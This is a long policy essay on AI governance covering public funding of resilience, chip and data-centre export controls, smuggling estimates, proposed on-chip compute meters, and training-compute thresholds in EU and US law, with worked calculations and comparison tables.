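Few people are willing to pay for resilience, though few oppose it. Suppose a flaw in a free program exposes 1,000 hospitals to an expected loss of $5,000 each, and finding and fixing it would cost $500,000. The fix is worth $5 million to the hospitals together, but no hospital would pay for it alone, and the volunteer who maintains the program gains nothing from it. Economists call such a benefit a public good and usually expect the state to provide it.

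States have their own reasons to hold back on protective measures. Voters rarely notice an epidemic that did not happen, and foreigners who contributed nothing get some of the benefit. Bernardi and colleagues name three further obstacles: the people who must act may not understand the danger, institutions may lack the money and skill to respond, and some defences need several countries to cooperate. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. In climate policy, adapting to a warmer world, as distinct from cutting emissions, receives 27% of the money. That figure does not show whether the share is right, and no one appears to have a comparable figure for AI.

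If governments will not pay for resilience, relying on it instead of controls means accepting the harm. This is a strong objection to people who oppose controls on production but have no plan to fund resilience. Controls also need money and competent officials. But supervising ten developers costs much less than protecting every hospital, bank and water company in the country, so a government with little money might reasonably start with the developers.

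Unlike controls on AI, spending on resilience also helps against attackers who don't use AI and against natural epidemics. It pays for better software, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production. Much of the money would be well spent even if the worst predictions about AI turned out to be wrong.

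## Controls on AI chips and data centres

A government has to find the most advanced AI developers before it can supervise them, and it can do so by tracking their chips. When critics argue that AI is too easy to copy for production controls to work, the exception that supporters most often raise is hardware, because people can't copy a data centre as they can a model or a training method.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the fullest case of this kind in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs, and conclude that compute is the easiest to govern. They expect the law to cover deployment too, but argue that rules on deployment alone would miss the gravest risks. For example, a thief can run a stolen model on too few chips for a regulator to notice, and a virus designed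 with it could spread worldwide.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they need big buildings, a great deal of electricity and heavy cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equal to that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, though, and a government could hide some of the chips underground or inside another industrial site.

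Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it. The owner can disconnect any customer, and a chip that is doing one customer's work can't do another's at the same time. By contrast, any number of researchers can download a paper on training methods, and the publisher can't take the copies back.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector who knows how many chips a building contains, and of what type, can estimate the largest training run its owner could complete there. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 100,000 of them could perform about

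100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Nobody can do a similar sum for the talent of a research team.

The last of the four properties is a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. Design has probably become less concentrated since then, as Epoch AI estimates that about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips shipped in a recent quarter. But ownership has become more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

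A government therefore needs the cooperation of only a few companies. But the United States has no direct authority over ASML in the Netherlands or TSMC in Taiwan, so it depends on its allies more than supporters of American controls sometimes acknowledge.

### Export licences, customer checks and registers

Under an export control, a government sets a performance limit and requires a licence to send any chip above it to certain countries. It can do the same for chipmaking machines, so that the buyer can't make its own chips. But the licensing officer who approves a sale has no direct way to see where the chip goes next or who uses it over the internet.

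Cloud companies can fill part of that gap, because most AI developers rent their chips. Under a know-your-customer rule, like the ones for banks, the cloud company checks who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version in which the company also adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal limit. The company doesn't have to look at the customer's data or code. A customer can get round the limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, unless those companies share their records.

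With a register of large clusters, the government would know where the chips are. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Malaysia now plans a similar requirement. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of individual chips, which would help inspectors notice missing chips.

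### Controls inside the chip

Ansari lists 20 hardware mechanisms and rates how close each is to practical use. The five below are ways of monitoring what people do with chips.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready now | They leave out chips that a developer owns, and work split among several companies |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Ready now where the customer cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
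| Customer checks | Near-term | Customers can move to another company or country |
| Monitoring a building's electricity | Ready now for rough detection | It can't tell AI training from a climate simulation |
| A meter on the chip that counts operations | Needs research and development | No working prototype exists |

The recognition software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That is accurate enough to justify asking a customer questions, but a false alarm rate of even a few percent would make the software's results a poor basis for accusing a foreign government of breaking a treaty.

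An on-chip meter would be the most useful of the five, because it would keep counting even if someone moved the chip. In one design, engineers would scatter up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each of which would disable part of it when a licence ran out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design seals the chip in a case with a separate processor that inspects everything going in or out. This design would be easier to protect, but it would give attackers a single target, and no one has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain. Nvidia built these for debugging, and software can access them, so Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined cheat.

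Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, which would then take another four years to become widespread. On that schedule, meters would not be common before about 2032.

The second stage might go faster than that. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips without meters would make up 16% of the world's AI computing power two years after the last one was sold (1 ÷ 2.5²), and less than 3% after four years. However, Barnett warns that the number of untracked chips matters as well as their share, since a state needs only enough of them for one large training run. He thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold.

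### The comparison with enriched uranium

Supporters of hardware controls often compare AI chips to enriched uranium because they see both as scarce physical inputs to a technology whose methods are no longer secret. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and weapons designers usually want around 90%. Enriching it takes specialised plants that inspectors have a fair chance of finding. Governments have therefore been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though the basic physics has been public for decades.

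Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and nuclear controls in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to do without, but the controls still required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading models within months. They add that a control on AI would erode constantly, whereas nobody had to rebuild the nuclear system every few years.

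The production of AI chips does face a physical bottleneck. China has money, engineers and strong reasons to make its own, yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if smugglers brought Huawei ten times the usable memory it could get from Chinese factories in 2028, the company would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

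But Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what happens after training. Every bomb contains its own uranium, so a state that wants ten bombs needs about ten times as much as for one. Chips don't become part of the model they train, so each further copy needs only enough chips to run it. Toner's point about falling costs also counts against comparing chips with uranium, because the amount of uranium a bomb needs doesn't fall every year. The comparison is therefore useful for thinking about a state that wants to train the next leading model, but misleading for a group that would be satisfied with last year's model.

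### American export rules since 2022

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The rule set limits on both a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections. A year later the Commerce Department replaced the connection limit with one on performance density, or computing power per unit area of silicon, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and capped sales to many countries, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

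Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when Commerce began requiring a licence to export it too. Commerce lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited imports of the H20.

In December 2025 Trump similarly agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, although it was far more powerful than the H20 and only about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Commerce Department published in January. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the US government charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Chinese buyers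 also had to screen the people who used the chips.

Few H200s reached China at first. Those sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). In the next quarter, sales of the H200 and related chips came to $2.4 billion. But around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland in large numbers. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Trump has since suggested that the United States might sell China the next generation, Blackwell, in two or three years.

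On 19 November a new rule took effect for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that a licence is now needed to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Running for a year at 40% of full speed, that many chips could do about 10²⁵ operations, roughly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, which makes it harder to evade the limit by using several buildings. It exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. Operators that already serve companies covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence or stop serving those customers.

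In effect, the US government uses chip suppliers to make foreign companies check their customers. A supplier must keep records of how a data centre screens its customers, and if the data centre won't explain its screening, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping anything.

The legal basis is uncertain because Commerce had treated cloud computing as outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had backed a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the extension. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. Commerce now says these rentals have broken the rules since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks.

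### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many banned chips have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing on the way to their buyers, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The other counts dealers in China's grey market, where reselling the chips is legal, and multiplies their number by how much each seems to sell. The middle values are 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close, but both methods rely partly on press investigations and may share some errors.

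Most of the uncertainty concerns undetected smuggling. If the 300,000 missing chips all reached China, the total number smuggled would be 375,000 if they made up 80% of it, or 3 million if they made up only 10%. Epoch AI allows for both detection rates, but its maximum is below 3 million because it also discounts allegations that no court has tested.

Enforcement has been thinly staffed. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad last year, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. When an officer visited a warehouse there in December 2025 to check on a company's servers, staff showed him dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones, prosecutors allege. The company had sent at least $510 million of servers to China. Congress has since funded more officers, and there should be 20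 by the end of this year.

Some buyers make little effort to hide their purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that universities across China listed restricted American hardware in government procurement documents. In one contract, Peking University's health science centre bought controlled networking equipment for a hospital's medical AI.

Renting chips remotely was at least as important as smuggling them until last month. Mint reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplies about 24% of China's AI computing power this year and smuggling about 22%. If both estimates are right, nearly half of the computing power available to Chinese companies has come through gaps in the controls. Some industry officials expect the new rule to push smaller data centres in Southeast Asia from renting out chips to smuggling them, since the chips are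 already there and the centres' Chinese customers may have to leave.

### The gap in compute and the gap in models

China still has far less AI computing power than the United States. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts the capacity that Chinese companies use through the cloud, and puts their share at about an eighth.

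Chip production figures can understate the gap because they don't account for how powerful each chip is. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* projects that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million AI accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world total, but Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

The gap between the countries' models is much narrower. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek estimated three to six months. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on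 12. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so those counts probably make its model look better than it is.

People who think the controls have failed often point to this short lag. But a sevenfold gap in compute may produce a lag of only months. Let k be the leader's advantage in compute, r the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, and g the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year. The follower reaches the leader's present ability after

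log k ÷ (log r + log g) years

The table takes k as 7 and g as 2.5, the recent growth in worldwide chip sales, and uses Barnett's range for r.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with a sevenfold gap | Extra lag if the gap doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 3 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 2 months |

The lags that researchers have measured, mostly between four and eight months, fit the lower two rows quite well. The calculation is crude because it treats each country as a single developer, assumes that better methods reach both countries at once, and leaves out other ways to catch up, such as training on an American model's answers. Still, it shows that a country can be far behind in hardware but only months behind in models.

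It also suggests that a tighter rule might add little. If the November rule removed all the rented capacity and Chinese companies replaced none of that 24%, the gap would grow by about a third and the lag by three to seven weeks. The effect could be larger if the most advanced training runs need a minimum cluster size that China cannot build, a threshold that a smooth formula would miss.

### How much of the gap the controls explain

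The effect of the controls depends on how many chips China would have bought without them, which isn't obvious. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than those two even without the controls. The Chinese government's own choices, not American rules, kept out the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so those chips had nearly as much computing power as all the chips that smugglers are thought to have brought in by the end of 2025.

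The grey market is better evidence that the controls have had some effect. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and people risk prison to supply them. Neither would happen if Chinese companies could easily get what they wanted legally or from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That is a good estimate of how much China might gain if the controls were fully relaxed and Beijing accepted the chips.

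The controls may also have had unwanted effects. BOFIT (2026), a research unit of the Bank of Finland, reports that restrictions on chips and tighter access to finance led Chinese developers to concentrate on efficiency. They have built models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and found ways to handle long texts with less compute. Several of these developers publish their models, so anyone can benefit, including the terrorists and criminals who worry supporters of nonproliferation. But developers everywhere have reasons to save compute, and no one can say how much of this work the controls caused.

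Another worry is that China will build its own supply chain and the United States will lose its influence over it. An article in American Affairs disputes the common view that China always wanted self-sufficiency in chips, and argues that the need to replace American suppliers now drives that goal. If so, the controls have a long-term drawback. The loss of influence doesn't look imminent, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

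### Which aims hardware controls can serve

Hardware controls are best suited to limiting how many organisations can train the most advanced models, or at least identifying those organisations, because a project that needs 100,000 chips has few possible suppliers and sites. Export rules have not stopped DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai from producing strong models, but they have probably made it harder for them to train at the scale of the largest American companies. A register of computing clusters would be useful even to a government that did not want to stop anyone from training models. For example, inspectors enforcing a duty to contain models during training could use it to know which buildings to visit.

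It is harder to use chip controls to keep a fixed capability away from small groups. Stored at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about a dozen H200s. The November rule allows a data centre to rent out around 750 H200s. A limit low enough to apply to a dozen of them would cover hospitals, universities and thousands of ordinary companies, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated. They also concede that narrow models can be dangerous with little compute. The voice-cloning model that needed only eight chips to train is a mild example.

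Large-scale misuse falls between these two cases. A criminal can run one copy of a model on a few chips, but he would need far more to run thousands of agents at once, or to run a model on a hard problem for weeks. A cloud company that checks its large customers has some chance of noticing him. The benefit is modest and depends on whether he rents from a company that checks or spreads the work over many that don't.

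Customer checks would also give officials a detailed record of who is doing what with AI, and the Commerce Department used its export powers against a domestic critic's models in June 2026. Sastry and colleagues would therefore reserve hardware controls for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, and have governments regularly review which chips the controls cover. Chips keep getting faster, so without these reviews a limit that covers only giant clusters today would cover much more ordinary machines within a few years.

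## Training compute as a trigger for legal duties

Legislators also use computing power to decide which developers the law should supervise. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model. A developer that crosses it may have to notify an official, test the model or guard it against theft, but can still train a model of any size. If legislators set the threshold in the wrong place, some developers will do needless paperwork and some risky models will escape scrutiny, but nobody will be stopped from buying chips, as they could be under an export limit.

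### Counting the operations

In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. These add up to the six operations in the common rule of thumb:

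training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. That is nearly four times the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but only 38% of the threshold above which California law treats a model as a frontier model.

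In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado surveys the statutes in force in 2026. The table adds two earlier American measures and the EU's lower compute threshold, above which a model counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Must be general in function | In force |
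| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | The developer can contest the label | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training compute must cost over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Strictest rules apply only to developers with $500 million in revenue | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶ | Follows California | Enacted |
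| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Follows California | Enacted |

A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would put the same number into federal law.

### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for using training compute to trigger legal duties. A developer plans the size of its model and dataset in advance, so it can estimate the compute before training begins. The law can then require precautions during the run, such as protection against theft. Cloud companies' usage records provide an outside check on the total. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can adjust a model to do badly on one test without making it much less useful, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a worse model.

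A compute threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 prices, renting chips would cost about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Few universities or startups could afford the larger run.

These advantages are mostly practical. Compute is connected to risk only indirectly. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³). Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy. They would use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and would base most safety measures on tests of the model.

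Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. A user base that large makes an assessment worth the cost, even though it doesn't show that the platform is harmful.

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk works in much the same way. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing such a risk without relying on the presumption based on training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

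### Whether compute tracks risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk. She observes that small models now regularly outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with less than 5% as many parameters. Developers achieved this with better data and training methods.

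Those comparisons overstate the problem because they use parameter counts, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10²⁴. Llama 3 8B, the better model, therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. A fivefold error is still large, because the European and Californian thresholds are only tenfold apart.

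Hooker's argument is stronger when she says that no government has justified its choice of threshold. Models far below either threshold already produce toxic text and leak personal data. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise find nothing in the research literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP are especially likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Supporters of the 10²⁶ threshold mostly wanted it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

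Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the laws use compute for. If a threshold only starts an inquiry, catching a harmless model does limited damage, because testing can show that it is harmless. But officials may never examine a dangerous model below the threshold. Wrongly including a model is therefore easier to correct than missing one, unless a regulator can designate models itself, as the Commission can, and has enough information to do so.

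Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set top percentage of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving percentile would stop the law from covering ever more models, but it would always cover some, even in a year when no model was dangerous. Developers also couldn't know before training whether their models would be covered, unless regulators used the previous year's figures.

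### Whether the line should rise or fall

At the slow end of the published range, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The compute that developers used for notable models, however, grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.

These trends are reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. Suppose a legislature wants to cover only the most advanced models and sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years of fourfold annual growth, the threshold should be 1.6 × 10²⁷. If the legislature instead wants to cover every model with the abilities that 10²⁶ FLOP produces today, the threshold should by then be 1.1 × 10²⁵. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 140, so the legislature has to decide which models it wants to cover before it can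 update the number sensibly.

A fixed compute threshold will cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when the US government first adopted that threshold in 2023. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025.

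The EU has been debating its compute threshold since at least 2025. France and Germany pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, recommended 10²⁶ with periodic reviews, as Ansari reports. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models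 were about to cross the threshold.

### Ability that training compute leaves out

Recent models can reason at length before they answer, and on many tasks they do better the longer they reason. The extra computing happens during inference, so a training threshold ignores it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

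effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual computing to answer a question, its effective training compute is 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On that question, a model below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold in the table can therefore perform like one above all of them.

The 0.7 is a rough average. Ord cites research that puts the figure between 0.5 and 1, so the effective compute in this example could be from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. Many methods also stop helping after a certain amount of reasoning. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and parts of hacking, which is one of the abilities that legislators worry about.

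Adding inference to the threshold is difficult. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer that takes 10,000 times as much reasoning needs about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Someone could ask more than a million such questions before the total reached 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold low enough to cover a single one would also cover a great deal of ordinary business use.

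Ord adds that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Legislators would then be partly regulating use, and a developer couldn't tell at the end of training which rules applied. He considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Nearly all leading developers had adopted that kind of training by mid-2025, so the lower threshold would probably become the main one.

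Inference scaling does have one advantage for regulators. Anyone who steals or downloads a model that needs vast amounts of inference still has to pay for the computing.

Ord and Caputo (2025) wrote when leading companies were reportedly getting little benefit from larger pre-training runs, and Caputo warned that this would undermine laws that rely on such runs. Large runs have continued, however. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Training compute still identifies many of the most capable models, but low training compute is now weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

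Distillation also weakens the link between a model's ability and its measured training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a 70-billion-parameter student learns from 5 trillion tokens, the student's own training takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1% of the teacher's. The student may still inherit much of the teacher's ability. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the distillation loophole and finds it in guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Heim and Koessler had recommended that guidance for measuring compute.

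A legislature could close the distillation loophole by adding the teacher model's compute to the student model's. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision. A broad version might impose a frontier laboratory's duties on many small developers, because many of them use some text that a leading model wrote. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* also considers the prospect of developers spreading a training run over many sites, which could make its total compute harder for outsiders to see.

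### Disputes over what to count

Even an honest developer may not know whether its training compute exceeds the legal threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, the repeated part of a run that crashed and restarted, or an experiment that didn't improve the model. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a regulator would also have to decide when training ends.

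These choices mattered less in 2024, when Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates from 2025 that all the later stages together made up 10% to 20% of training compute, and many observers expected that share to rise. If pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the later stages make up 20% of the total, counting every stage brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and puts the model above California's threshold, which it would not reach on pre-training alone. The AI Act's explanatory text favours a broad count that includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

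Developers also report their own compute figures, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check them. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. This hardly matters for a company well above the threshold, since it already wants to save millions of dollars on chips. A company just above the threshold might well use less compute in its training run, or choose a counting method that gives a lower figure.

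### SB 1047

Critics of California's SB 1047 objected that as computing got cheaper, the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover far more than the leading models. The drafters responded by limiting the bill to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million.

At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to meet both tests. They report that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so after one doubling the cost test would have required about 2.9 × 10²⁶. The cost test would therefore have raised the threshold automatically. That suits a law about the most advanced models, but over time it would have exempted new models as capable as those the bill first covered.

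The bill also needed a rule for models modified by someone other than the original developer. In June 2024 its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said that the original developer would not be liable once another party had fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the original compute. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, pointed to Dolphin, a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B. The fine-tuning took about 0.03% of the original training time, yet Dolphin no longer repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and the Uyghurs. Under the 25% rule, Qwen's developer would have remained responsible for behaviour that an outsider had introduced with very little training.

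Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He questioned whether a threshold should depend on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model" or on the system's actual risks, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* reports. In his veto message, he also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and said that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

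Newsom's objection is valid but incomplete, because someone has to examine a model to learn its actual risks. Without a filter, the state would have to examine every developer's models or wait for complaints. Transformer defends thresholds for this reason, as the best available way to limit the burden of regulation. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its strictest rules for companies with large revenues.

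OpenAI's o1-mini provided strong evidence against SB 1047's compute trigger. The company released o1-mini, a much smaller version of its reasoning model o1, in the month of the veto. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, but its training compute was almost certainly too low for the bill to cover it.

### A trigger based on the company

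Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, legal duties would apply to a company once its yearly budget for AI research or for compute passed a set amount, rather than depending on the compute used to train a particular model. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change faster than legislators can list them.

Basing legal duties on a company's spending would avoid much of the work of counting training compute. A regulator would check the company's accounts each year and wouldn't have to decide whether a crashed training run counts twice. OpenAI's small models would be covered because OpenAI spends so much, whatever each model cost to train. The regulator could also examine dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a leak of valuable research methods. It could still require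 tests of individual models.

But spending is still a proxy. The table applies four triggers to five hypothetical developers that all sell in Europe and California. For SB 1047's cost test, it uses Heim and Koessler's prices.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly AI spending | Yearly revenue | EU, 10²⁵ | SB 1047 | SB 53, strictest rules | $1 billion in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
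| Established laboratory | 3 × 10²⁶ | $5 billion | $4 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rich laboratory with few sales | 2 × 10²⁶ | $1.5 billion | $50 million | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient newcomer | 4 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | $50 million | Yes | No | No | No |
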